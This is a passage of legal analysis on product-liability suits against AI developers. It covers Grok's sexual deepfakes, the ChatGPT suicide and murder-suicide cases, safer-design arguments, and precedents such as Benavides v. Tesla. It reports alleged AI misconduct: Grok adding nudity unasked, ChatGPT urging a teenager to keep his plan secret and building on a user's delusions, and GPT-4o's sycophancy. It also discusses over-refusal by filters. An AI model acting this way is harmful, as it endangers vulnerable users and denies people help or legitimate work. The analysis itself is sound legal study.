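Users seem to have requested most of the known images. KQED quotes the instruction "Remove her clothes", and Doe's own lawyers write that X users "flooded Grok with these requests" and that an X user asked for the bikini picture of Doe. The adults who made images of the teenagers also wanted sexual material. The person pictured suffers the same injury whether or not a user requested the image. But in these cases the model carried out a harmful request, and xAI can blame the user, as it did in July when it sued a man in South Carolina, according to Gizmodo.

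Doe's lawyers allege excess output in one paragraph of her complaint, where they say that the "spicy" mode would "almost always" show a woman naked from the waist up even if the user had not asked for nudity. They cite press tests, including the one that produced the Taylor Swift video in August 2025. "Almost always" is doubtful, because in that test the preset sometimes added only suggestive movement. None of the three suits appears to rest on an image in which the preset undressed someone without being asked, so the clearest evidence of excess output concerns people who have not sued.

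### The safer designs that the plaintiffs propose

Doe's lawyers list five precautions that they call standard in the industry. A company can remove sexual and abusive pictures from the training data, as the lawyers say OpenAI and Google both do. It can hire outside experts to try to provoke harmful outputs before release (red teaming). It can also screen prompts, give the model written instructions against sexual deepfakes, and run a classifier on each finished image before anyone sees it.

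The lawyers say of red teaming and each of the filters that if xAI had used it properly, "the deepfakes would never have been created". No filter is that good, but a plaintiff generally has to show only that the precaution would more likely than not have prevented her injury. A filter that stops 90% of such images meets that standard for almost anyone in them. If it stops only 40%, it might still be well worth installing, but no single victim could show that it would probably have helped her, unless the court accepts that reducing her risk is enough.

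A precaution also has to match the kind of output. Screening prompts would catch "remove her clothes" but not a request for a festival video, because nothing in that request is objectionable. A classifier that checks the finished output can catch nudity in either case. Filtering the training data can also help in both cases by making the model less able to draw nudity, but it may make the model worse at drawing bodies.

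The lawyers quote an instruction that xAI published for Grok, which gives the model "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" beyond certain core policies. A separate safety instruction prohibited material showing the sexual abuse of children. The quoted text strongly suggests that xAI did not try to stop sexual deepfakes of adults. It is weaker evidence about sexual content that users did not request, because allowing a model to produce adult content on request is different from telling it to add such content. The published instructions are also for a particular version of Grok's chat model, so the plaintiffs will need to show that the image editor on X used the same text. The lawyers' account of OpenAI's and Google's instructions relies on press reports because neither company publishes them.

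Lieff Cabraser similarly alleges in the teenagers' suit that Grok had instructions to assume "good intent" when a user wrote "teenage" or "girl". Deleting that instruction would cost nothing, but the plaintiffs would still have to show that the instruction affected the output, perhaps by sending the model the same requests with and without it.

Doe also proposes stopping Grok from posting altered images publicly and letting it delete its own posts when the person shown objects. Neither change would require Grok to refuse any image request. Deletion would not have spared Doe the initial shock, but it could have reduced her exposure from three days to a few minutes. Some people would abuse the procedure to remove harmless pictures, but that is a small drawback. These two alternatives may be the easiest in the complaint to prove.

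### What developers report about their safeguards

Keeping explicit features off by default uses almost no extra computing and still lets adults turn them on. How much harm this prevents depends on how many people do. A change to access on X gives a rough idea. On 8 January xAI limited image generation there to paying subscribers. Doe's lawyers complain that the requests "did not slow down", and cite an estimate of 1,500 sexualised deepfakes an hour on the following day. The Center's figure of three million images in eleven days, however, averages more than 11,000 an hour. The two figures come from different researchers, and a paywall is not the same as an off-by-default setting, but the comparison suggests that the restriction reduced the number considerably.

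A default can be more effective against excess output than those figures imply. People who want sexual deepfakes will look for the setting that turns it off, but someone making a festival video will probably leave it on and never receive the nudity. For an agent, the equivalent is a narrow set of permissions that the user can widen.

**Output classifiers.** In September 2025, OpenAI published a system card, a report on a model's risks and safeguards, for its video model Sora 2. The company said that its protections stopped 98.4% of attempts to make sexual videos with a real person's likeness and allowed 97.6% of acceptable requests in the same category. OpenAI had chosen difficult prompts for the test, so the protections would probably make fewer errors of both kinds on ordinary requests.

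The hypothetical image service described earlier handles 100 million requests a year and causes $20 million of harm. At OpenAI's error rates, a classifier would prevent about $19.7 million of that harm. It would cost $3 million to run and would wrongly block 2.4 million requests, costing users $12 million at $5 each. Leaving it out would still be a defect, but the classifier's benefit would exceed its costs by only $4.7 million. The margin grows if the software replaces each flagged picture with a new one. If the second attempt costs ten cents and comes out clean, the user still gets a picture, and the cost of wrongful blocks falls from $12 million to $240,000.

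In January 2025 Anthropic reported that classifiers guarding against questions about weapons cut the success rate of attempts to defeat its model's protections from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals in ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, too small a change to distinguish from chance, and the computing required rose by 23.7%. A year later Anthropic described a version that wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic and needed a fortieth of the computing of a single classifier reading each full exchange. These figures show that a company's 2025 estimate of the computing required could be badly out of date by 2026, but they do not measure how well an image filter would work, because weapons questions differ from nudity.

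In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating ChatGPT users' ages from how they use their accounts. Adults it mistakes for teenagers get a restricted service until they prove their age, for instance with a selfie. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in March that the system had at one stage classified about 12% of minors as adults. Even a perfect age check would not have protected the teenagers in the Grok suit, because the people using the software were adults. Such a check could matter a great deal in a case like Sewell Setzer's, where the user was 14.

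**Refusal or referral in a crisis.** In October 2025 OpenAI tested a new version of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The model met OpenAI's own standards in 91% of them, up from 77% for the previous version. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk, and wrongly refused 0.075% of harmless ones. In longer test conversations it scored 86%, compared with 56% for an earlier model, Opus 4.1. The longer tests are closer to the conversations in the lawsuits, since Adam Raine talked to ChatGPT for months.

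| Safeguard and test | Harm that got through | Harmless requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit feature off by default | Depends on how many users turn it on | An extra step for adults who want it |
| OpenAI's protections for Sora 2, 2025 | 1.6% of attempts at sexual video of a real person | 2.4% of acceptable test requests |
| Anthropic's weapons classifiers, January 2025 | 4.4% of attempts | 0.38 points more refusals |
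| OpenAI's age estimates, 2026 | About 12% of minors at one stage | Some adults have to prove their age |
| OpenAI's crisis responses, October 2025 | 9% of difficult conversations | No comparable figure |
| Anthropic's crisis responses, December 2025 | 1.4% of single messages, 14% of longer conversations | 0.075% of harmless messages |

The rows cannot be compared with one another because each company wrote its own tests and decided what counted as a failure. A plaintiff's expert would want to send the same requests, including some from people like the plaintiff, to several systems.

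### Proving that the design was practicable

A competitor's product is persuasive evidence because it shows that someone has already built and sold the safer design. In July 2026, NPR reporters found that Google's and OpenAI's chatbots refused the prompt "put her in a bikini", while a free version of Grok returned an error. But the test came six months after most of the harm. According to the same NPR article, carried by Michigan Public, Google, OpenAI and xAI had all updated their image tools in 2025 in ways that let users strip people down to bikinis. If so, the "industry standard" in Doe's complaint may have been looser in practice than her lawyers suggest.

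Reuters ran a better-timed test in mid-January 2026. Its reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and colleagues and asked for sexualised versions, and Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama declined the same or nearly the same requests. Their refusals are good evidence that refusing was feasible that month. The test did not measure how often any of the four adds nudity to an innocent request, so a plaintiff with an excess-output claim would need a different test.

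A company's own product can be even better evidence. In the August 2025 test, Grok declined direct requests for nude pictures, so xAI had some means of withholding sexual images well before the January suits. xAI would struggle to argue that it could not apply similar limits to videos of real adults, though it could still argue about cost and accuracy.

Adam Raine's parents similarly allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, while the conversations continued. If that is right, OpenAI already had the classifier and only needed to make it trigger a response, such as a crisis referral or an end to the conversation. The dispute would then shift from whether OpenAI could detect the danger to what it should have done next, and how many other users the same threshold would have interrupted.

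Internal tests are the best source for the excess rate, because only the company can count outputs across its whole service. They may also show that engineers proposed a filter and managers rejected it. Doe's lawyers have little of this evidence yet, and they cite public posts from July 2025 in which an xAI employee said the safety team "urgently" needed staff. Those posts show that the team was understaffed shortly before Grok Imagine launched, but not which safeguards it had built.

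Under the Third Restatement, a plaintiff need not build a prototype if a qualified expert can explain why the alternative design was practicable. Before admitting the testimony, a federal judge will examine whether the expert used reliable methods and enough data. An expert who runs a commercial image classifier on Grok's outputs and reports its false positives and false negatives should pass easily. Testimony that "better training" would have made a chatbot less agreeable may be excluded if the expert has no trained model to test.

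Either side could use Stability AI's history. The company said in 2022 that it had filtered explicit material from the training data of Stable Diffusion 2, which proved much less popular than the versions before and after it. Lawyers for the teenagers say that the company then removed the restrictions to win users back. Stability AI replies that any suggestion that safety is not a top priority is "categorically wrong". The filtered version is strong evidence that a safer design was feasible, since the company built and released it. Its unpopularity is evidence that the safer design was less useful, but a court would need to know why people disliked it. The court should consider the loss to users who could no longer draw a convincing human figure, but there seems to be no good reason to give any weight to the disappointment of those who wanted illegal images.

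### Fixes made after the harm

X said in January that limiting Grok's image tools to paid accounts would improve accountability, the Associated Press (2026) reported. A juror might see that limit, and the ban on editing real people into revealing clothing, as proof that xAI could have done the same in December. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 largely prevents plaintiffs from using either measure that way.

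The rule bars a party from proving negligence, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning with evidence of later measures that would have made the injury less likely. It is meant to avoid punishing companies for making their products safer. But a judge may admit the evidence for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness or, "if disputed", showing that a precaution was feasible. If xAI's engineers testify that Grok could not have blocked such edits, Doe's lawyers can respond with evidence of the January changes. xAI can prevent that by conceding that the changes were possible and disputing only whether they were worth making.

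Whether the rule applies also depends on timing. Three of the plaintiffs in Doe's case say that Grok altered their pictures in the first five days of January. All of xAI's fixes came later, so the rule applies to those fixes. In the teenagers' case, one of the new plaintiffs alleges that her stepfather was still sending requests to Grok in February. The January announcement came before any images made after mid-January, so the rule does not exclude it as evidence about those images. Her lawyers could ask why the fix did not work. The changes were incomplete, since reporters found that a free X account in California could still produce nonconsensual images after the company's statements, according to Baldocchi.

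The rule does not normally cover changes by companies outside the lawsuit, so a plaintiff suing xAI could point to a filter that Google added in March. Many federal courts will also admit a company's later study of what went wrong, even if they exclude the repair that followed.

California's state courts are much more open to this evidence. In *Ault v. International Harvester Co.* (1974), a man injured when his off-road vehicle fell into a canyon blamed its aluminium gearbox. The California Supreme Court let him show that the manufacturer had switched to a stronger metal after the accident, holding that the state's version of the rule does not apply to strict liability. It reasoned that a mass producer will not risk many more lawsuits by leaving a dangerous product unimproved just to keep evidence of the improvement from a jury.

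The coordinated suits against OpenAI are in a California state court, while the two class actions over Grok are in federal court, where judges generally apply the federal rule on evidence of later improvements even when state law governs the claim. The Raines should therefore find it easier than Doe to show a jury such evidence, at least on their strict-liability claims. They could use OpenAI's October 2025 results, in which experts found that the new model gave 52% fewer undesirable answers about suicide and self-harm than GPT-4o, the model their son had used. OpenAI can reply that having a design in October does not prove it was available in April.

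### The state-of-the-art defence

That reply is a version of the state-of-the-art defence, under which a company is not liable for omitting a safety measure that nobody could practicably have used at the time. In *Boatland of Houston v. Bailey* (1980), a man thrown from a motorboat was killed by its propeller. His family argued that the boat should have had a switch to stop the engine if the driver fell out. The Texas Supreme Court held that the seller could present evidence that such switches were not on the market when it sold the boat, and upheld the jury's verdict for the seller.

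States weigh the defence differently. In Texas, the plaintiff must prove that the alternative was feasible, so a company can win on this point without proving anything. New Jersey's product liability statute generally protects a manufacturer if no practical and technically feasible alternative existed when the product left its control. The defence is weakest in California, where jurors may use hindsight.

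The state of the art is different from what most companies in an industry do. Learned Hand, the judge behind the formula in *Carroll Towing*, dealt with this in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost their barges in a storm that working radios would have warned their crews about in time. Few tug owners supplied radios, but Hand held that an entire industry can lag behind the precautions available to it. If Google's and OpenAI's tools also undressed people in 2025, that would weaken Doe's claim about industry standards, but it wouldn't show that xAI's design was acceptable.

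The relevant date is also open to argument, since a company can change a hosted model at any time. A car leaves the factory once, but each new version of Grok, and each picture it generates, arguably leaves xAI's control on the day it goes live. If courts accept that, a developer would have to keep up with safeguards as they improve, and the defence would protect it only for as long as it took to adopt them.

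xAI can hardly claim that nobody knew how to filter nudity in January 2026, so the defence is of little use to it. A developer accused of making a chatbot too agreeable in 2024 has a better claim to it. But progress since then will make jurors wonder how hard the problem was. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that its new model handled 97% of difficult test conversations about emotional reliance properly, compared with 50% for a version released only that summer.

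### Whether liability makes models refuse too much

Developers and free-speech advocates worry that liability will make models refuse harmless requests. Someone harmed by a chatbot may sue for millions of dollars. But when a filter blocks a medical student's anatomy diagram or won't let a novelist's character mention suicide, the user has almost no legal claim and will probably just try another product. A developer that is liable for harmful outputs but not for needless refusals has a reason to set its filters too strictly, even if the extra refusals hurt its users more than they protect anyone.

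The risk-utility test is supposed to correct for this by counting refusals against the safer design. It does so at trial if the company presents good data and the jury takes it seriously. But most cases settle first, and a cautious lawyer may advise blocking a whole subject to avoid being sued at all. Competition discourages such blocking. Stable Diffusion 2 lost users, and Doe's lawyers argue that xAI advertised Grok's willingness to answer "spicy questions" that other systems reject. The published figures so far don't support the worst fears of overblocking, since Anthropic's wrongful refusals were well under 1% in its tests. But developers choose what to publish, and a low average could hide a much higher rate for sex educators or people who write about abuse.

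The worry has less force for excess output, because the remedy is usually to deliver only what the user asked for. A user who requested a video of a singer at a festival still gets that video if the system doesn't add nudity. Likewise, a chatbot can provide a packing list without adding unsolicited praise for the user's decision to stop taking heart medication.

Conversations about suicide are harder because refusing to engage can also cause harm. A person who confides in a chatbot and receives only a phone number may feel dismissed and stop talking to anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore score the quality of the reply in their tests and do not automatically count a refusal as a success. If courts treat ending the conversation as the only safer design, developers will have good reason to build chatbots that do so. A plaintiff could instead propose a model that keeps talking, does not encourage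 the person's plan and steers them towards help. That design is probably better for users, but an expert would find it much harder to prove that it would have prevented a particular death.

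## How courts have treated behaviour nobody programmed

A developer can answer most claims about excess output by pointing out, usually correctly, that no employee wrote the harmful reply. Nobody at OpenAI wrote the sentences that Adam Raine read, just as nobody at Instagram picks the next video for a particular child. A California statute now bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, but a plaintiff there must still connect the reply to something the company did.

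Negligence law has long dealt with a similar problem. A company is liable only for dangers it could have foreseen, but it need not have foreseen the details. In *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992), a man's trenching machine hit an underground cable at a spot a power company employee had marked as safe. The Florida Supreme Court held that the company did not have to foresee exactly how the accident would happen. In *Ballard v. Uribe* (1986), the California Supreme Court wrote that a judge deciding whether a duty exists should consider whether a category of careless conduct is likely enough to cause "the kind of harm experienced".

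Lawyers have applied this reasoning to driver-assistance software, then to social media and now to chatbots. Only the driver-assistance and social media cases have produced verdicts.

### A car that kept steering

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* recounts that he was trying to book a flight by phone when he dropped the phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign where the road ended in a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and Dillon Angulo were standing beside the Tahoe. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was badly injured.

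Autopilot combined cruise control with automatic steering. The cruise control would have held the car to 45 miles an hour on that road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and doing 62. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) records that the car detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. The car did not brake or sound an alarm. McGee later accepted that watching the road had been his job, but he also testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes.

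The plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla* blamed two design decisions. The owner's manual said that automatic steering was for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let drivers use it on a two-lane country road with stop signs. Autopilot also did little to make sure that drivers were watching. It judged attention by the force of their hands on the steering wheel, and some owners got around this by wedging an orange into the wheel, according to Marquette Law School. A driver who ignored the warnings got a "strikeout", which turned Autopilot off until he shifted into park and back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car.

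Tesla argued that McGee alone had caused the crash. In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom refused to end the design claim on that ground. She wrote that an injury can have several legal causes, and the plaintiffs had evidence that Autopilot's design made drivers "complacent". If Tesla had reduced that danger, McGee would probably have been paying more attention. Tesla could hardly call such inattention unforeseeable, because its own systems had recorded McGee's strikeouts and its surveys showed that many consumers thought a car with Autopilot could drive itself.

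Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that in August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. The jury ordered Tesla to pay $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. McGee, whom the jury held mainly responsible, had already settled with the plaintiffs. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it.

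Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of those states want the court to overturn the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $128 million. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that nothing Tesla did was reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. The appeal was pending when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) last updated its account of the case.

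*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), from business groups, attacks the design theory itself. It says the jury faulted Tesla for omitting software that confines Autopilot to suitable roads, a camera that watches the driver, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. It argues that none of these was customary in 2019 and that Florida law judges a design by the knowledge available when the product was made. It adds that braking for objects off the road could make a car stop for no reason and be hit from behind. It also warns that a company that adds one safety feature could become liable for not adding more.

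Their point about braking is fair, and a chatbot that stops whenever a user sounds unhappy would have a similar drawback. They are less convincing on restricting Autopilot to suitable roads. The plaintiffs' experts said Cadillac was already doing this with its own system, and in 2017 federal crash investigators had urged carmakers to limit such software to the conditions it was designed for.

*Benavides* is still an imperfect precedent for claims about generative AI. Tesla did not argue that its software had behaved unpredictably. The car largely did what its engineers had built it to do, and it was the driver who behaved in a way nobody had programmed. But a plaintiff suing a chatbot company could make good use of the conflict between Tesla's manual and its software. Developers often publish policies forbidding outputs that their systems readily produce, and Bloom did not treat the manual's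 written restriction as a substitute for one in the product.

### Apps that reward a habit

Social media companies have also faced lawsuits over things their users did. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of two boys who died in a car crash in Wisconsin blamed Snapchat's Speed Filter, which let users show their speed. The car reached 123 miles an hour before it left the road and hit a tree, and a passenger had opened the filter shortly before the crash. The app rewarded users with trophies and streaks without explaining how to earn them, and the parents alleged that many young people believed a picture taken at 100 miles an hour would earn a reward.

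The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar the parents' negligence claim, even though Snap had never promised a reward for speeding and the app warned against using the filter while driving. It reasoned that the parents were suing Snap as the designer of a filter and a reward system, and that Snap could have made both safer without editing anyone's messages. The court accepted that a company can have a duty to avoid encouraging dangerous behaviour, even if users work out the supposed reward for themselves, but it did not decide whether Snap's design was negligent.

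Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers used a similar method in the federal multidistrict litigation against Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap. In 2023 she assessed each feature that the plaintiffs criticised, without deciding whether a whole social media platform is a product. She let claims proceed over weak parental controls, poor age checks and the difficulty of deleting an account. But she held that Section 230 barred design-defect claims about endless feeds and algorithms that promote compulsive use, because those features publish other people's posts.

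The feature-by-feature method therefore helped the plaintiffs least with the part of the product that had learned its behaviour from data. If courts keep treating a model's output as the company's own, plaintiffs suing over a chatbot are in a better position, because they can challenge the training and instructions that shape its replies as well as the controls around them.

By contrast, the California state court handling parallel cases dismissed the strict-liability claims but kept the negligence claims in the suit by a woman known as K.G.M. The court reasoned that social media is intangible, and that people use it in such different ways that neither of California's tests for a defective design would work. It said that applying product law would be like fitting "a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole", and thought that negligence could adapt better to new technology. SCOCAblog's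 *The platform is the product* describes this reasoning and argues that the court was wrong.

Another California judge disagreed in *Neville v. Snap*, a suit over teenagers who died after buying fentanyl through Snapchat. The judge called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and let the product claims continue. SCOCAblog adds that users' different feeds all come from a design the company supplies to everyone. The point applies at least as well to chatbots, since millions of people receive different replies from the same model. One advantage of the *K.G.M.* court's approach, though, is that under negligence jurors can consider directly what a company knew and what it did about it, without first having to classify the app.

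In March 2026 the jury found Meta and Google liable even though the strict-liability claims had gone. It found that they "knew or should reasonably have known" of the danger, MLex reported. Half of the $6 million award was punitive, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). Good Morning America reported that ten of the twelve jurors sided with the plaintiff on every question about negligence and warnings; a civil plaintiff in California needs nine. The judge later refused the companies a new trial, according to OpenClassActions' *Meta, YouTube Denied New Trial After $6M Addiction Verdict*, and an appeal could take many months.

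Other cases from 2026 are less informative about design. The day before the *K.G.M.* verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, but for misleading consumers about safety, Michigan Public reported. The first federal test case, brought by a Kentucky school district, ended in a settlement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Giants to Pay $27 Million in School Suit Accord* (2026), so no jury considered the claims that Gonzalez Rogers had allowed. About 1,200 other districts still had cases then, according to the Daily Journal. Meta also settled with state attorneys general in August.

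### The suits over ChatGPT

The plaintiffs in the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, which a California court coordinated in February 2026, take the same approach. In their petition, filed with the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), they blame features of ChatGPT rather than claiming that anyone at OpenAI wrote a harmful reply. They cite its memory for intimate details, human mannerisms, tendency to prolong conversations, constant availability, and "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions". The lawyers argue that these features made users dependent on the chatbot and reinforced their delusions.

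Two of the plaintiffs, Adam Raine's father and the bank representing a murdered woman's estate, opposed the coordination, while OpenAI supported it. Coordinating the cases makes it easier to investigate features they share. It could also make individual transcripts less prominent, even though they will show whether ChatGPT went beyond what a particular user wanted.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the alleged offer to draft a suicide note may not be the only time ChatGPT did more than Adam asked. His parents also allege that he wrote of wanting to leave a sign of his plan in his room so that someone would find it and stop him. ChatGPT allegedly urged him not to, and told him to make their conversation the first place where someone really saw him. If the transcript confirms this, the reply went beyond anything he had asked for and worked against his stated wish to be stopped.

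Adam's parents count 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT and 213 by their son. The difference suggests that the chatbot kept returning to the subject, but some of its mentions may have been advice to seek help. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the parents' complaint also alleges that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but decided not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

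OpenAI denies responsibility and told the court in November 2025 that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). *OpenAI Disputes Liability in Teen Suicide Case*, an automated news digest from Particle.news, adds that the company cited more than 100 messages directing him to crisis help, risk factors that predated his use of the chatbot, and Section 230. OpenAI submitted the full transcripts under seal, so outsiders cannot check either side's account.

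Those crisis messages support OpenAI's argument that it warned Adam many times and tried to direct him elsewhere. But they could also help his parents, because it is hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen such a conversation when the system detected the danger a hundred times. A jury would have to decide whether the other replies undid the warnings. No court has yet found that ChatGPT said what the parents allege, that its design was defective or that it caused Adam's death.

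**Lyons v. OpenAI.** In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in state court that December, alleging that ChatGPT "validated a user's paranoid delusions about his own mother" (Fortune, 2025). Emily Lyons, who administers Soelberg's estate, filed a separate suit in federal court on 29 December.

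Lyons alleges that ChatGPT told Soelberg that he was not crazy, that someone had implanted computer chips in his brain, and that people he knew were trying to kill him. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* also quotes the complaint by his mother's estate, which says that ChatGPT "eagerly accepted every seed" of his delusions and built them into a universe. The estate thus concedes that some of the ideas were his, so the excess would be what ChatGPT added. A man who asks whether his mother is spying on him wants an answer, and a reasonable reader would not take his question as a request for more evidence of a conspiracy.

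Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause Lyons's case in April 2026. According to Courthouse News, he reasoned that a court could find that GPT-4o encouraged violence against others without finding that it encouraged self-harm, or the reverse. OpenAI might also have known about only one of these risks, which matters to the claim that it failed to warn. The order did not rule on ChatGPT's design, but it suggests that "harm to vulnerable users" may be too broad a category when a court considers what OpenAI should have foreseen.

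The number of lawsuits has grown much faster than the case law. In July 2026 plaintiffs' lawyers told the San Francisco court that the number of suits could rise from about two dozen to at least 50 (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). On 14 October eight states sued OpenAI separately, with many claims that resemble those Meta had just settled (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Two days later Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, including one by the family of Mathias Habib. As of early December, no jury appears to have decided a ChatGPT case, and no court appears to have ruled on whether the chatbot's design was defective.

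### What the withdrawn update shows about OpenAI's knowledge

OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in late April 2025 gives these plaintiffs some of their best evidence about foreseeability. In an explanation published on 2 May, the company said the update had aimed to please users in ways that included "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions", and that such behaviour could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. Although nobody at OpenAI had programmed any particular flattering reply, the company could describe this type of reply and explain why it was dangerous.

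OpenAI also identified a likely cause: it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thought this had weakened another signal that limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the update because other test results looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it.

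This evidence is much stronger in some cases than in others. Soelberg died more than three months after the withdrawal. From May 2025, OpenAI would struggle to deny knowing that a chatbot could reinforce a distressed person's beliefs, but it can argue that it dealt with the problem by restoring an earlier version. Lyons's lawyers would then need to show that the restored version still had the fault, and that OpenAI knew or should have known this.

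Adam Raine died before the update came out, so his parents can use its withdrawal only to argue that the problem was easy to discover once somebody looked. Older research may help them more. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that five leading chatbots, including OpenAI's GPT-4, were consistently sycophantic, and that people's preference for agreeable answers probably contributed to this. A careful developer would have known of that risk before releasing GPT-4o in May 2024.

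The defendant's knowledge matters most to the negligence and warning claims and to punitive damages. It matters less to a strict-liability design claim in California, where jurors may use hindsight. If the plaintiffs in the coordinated cases lose their strict-liability claims, as happened in *K.G.M.*, they will depend much more on evidence of what the defendant knew.

### From the design choice to the type of behaviour

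In each of these cases, the plaintiffs looked behind the unprogrammed behaviour for a decision that people had made.

| Case | Behaviour nobody programmed | Choice that the plaintiffs blame | Furthest stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Benavides* | A driver stopped watching the road | Letting Autopilot run on unsuitable roads, with weak checks on attention | Verdict against Tesla, under appeal |
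| *Lemmon* | Young people drove at extreme speeds | A speed filter in an app that gave unexplained rewards | Appeals court let the claim proceed |
| *K.G.M.* | A child used apps compulsively | Features that prolonged use | Negligence verdict, being contested |
| *Raine* | A chatbot allegedly urged secrecy | Instructions and training that favoured keeping the user talking | No finding on the facts |
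| *Lyons* | A chatbot allegedly built on delusions | Training that rewarded agreement | No finding on the facts |

The courts that let these claims proceed accepted, at least at that stage, that it was enough for a company's design choice to have plausibly made a dangerous type of behaviour more likely. They did not require evidence that the company had intended the behaviour or predicted the exact event. Judge Conway's order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* fits this pattern, since she focused on choices such as programming characters with human mannerisms.

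Tesla, Snap and Meta could each blame a driver or a user for the behaviour in question, but when a chatbot encourages someone unasked, the behaviour comes from the developer's own system. This should make it easier to attribute the reply to the developer, although the developer can still argue that a later suicide or crime broke the chain of causation.

Whether a harm was foreseeable depends largely on how broadly a court defines the type of harm. In the Florida State University case, OpenAI says that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360. If a court defines the type that narrowly, almost no harm is foreseeable. A plaintiff could argue at the other extreme that a model trained on the internet will foreseeably produce every kind of harmful text, but foreseeability would then be meaningless because it would cover every output.

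A sensible definition lies between the two, and the design choice can help to identify it. If an instruction never to end a conversation makes a chatbot more likely to discourage users from confiding in their families, the relevant type is discouraging outside help. That type is specific enough for testers to count, yet general enough that a developer could anticipate it. The exact words Adam read would not matter. But evidence about that instruction would do little to explain a reply that falsely claimed there were computer chips in someone's brain.

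### Whether anyone can trace one reply to one decision

A developer may accept that its training made a type of reply more common but deny that anyone can prove the training caused the reply in question. A model's answer depends on billions of parameters, the whole conversation so far and random sampling, so no engineer can point to the line of code that made ChatGPT write a particular sentence. A model with a better design might also have written that sentence.

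The experts in *Benavides* faced a milder version of this problem. Mary Cummings, who testified for the plaintiffs, could not say whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency brakes or the brakes had failed on their own. The plaintiffs said the relationship between the systems was "opaque" because complex algorithms ran them. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida did not make them answer that question before trial, because they had reliable expert evidence that Tesla's decisions about driver monitoring and where Autopilot could operate had contributed substantially to the crash, whatever had happened inside the braking software.

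Tesla also pointed out that McGee might have reached for his phone in any car. Bloom agreed that no design could rule this out, but wrote that the plaintiffs did not have to disprove it with certainty. They did need more than speculation, because Florida law requires a plaintiff to show that the defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in the injury.

With a chatbot, the excess rate can supply that probability. Let *r*₁ be the rate at which the actual design produces a certain type of reply, and *r*₀ the rate under the safer design. The share of such replies that the design choice accounts for is

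(*r*₁ − *r*₀) / *r*₁

Suppose a chatbot instructed to keep users talking discourages people in distress from seeking help in 30 of every 10,000 conversations with them. Without the instruction, it does so in 10. The instruction then accounts for 20 of the 30 replies, or 67%, so it probably caused any given one. If the figures were 15 and 10, the instruction would account for only a third, and no single plaintiff could show that removing it would probably have helped her. The same problem arises with a filter that stops fewer than half of harmful images.

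Courts already use statistical measures of risk to decide causation in drug cases. In 1995, on remand from the Supreme Court in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, the Ninth Circuit rejected claims that a morning-sickness drug had caused birth defects. Applying California law, it required the families' statistical evidence to show that the drug more than doubled the risk. A plaintiff complaining of a slight increase in an AI model's agreeableness would probably struggle to meet that standard.

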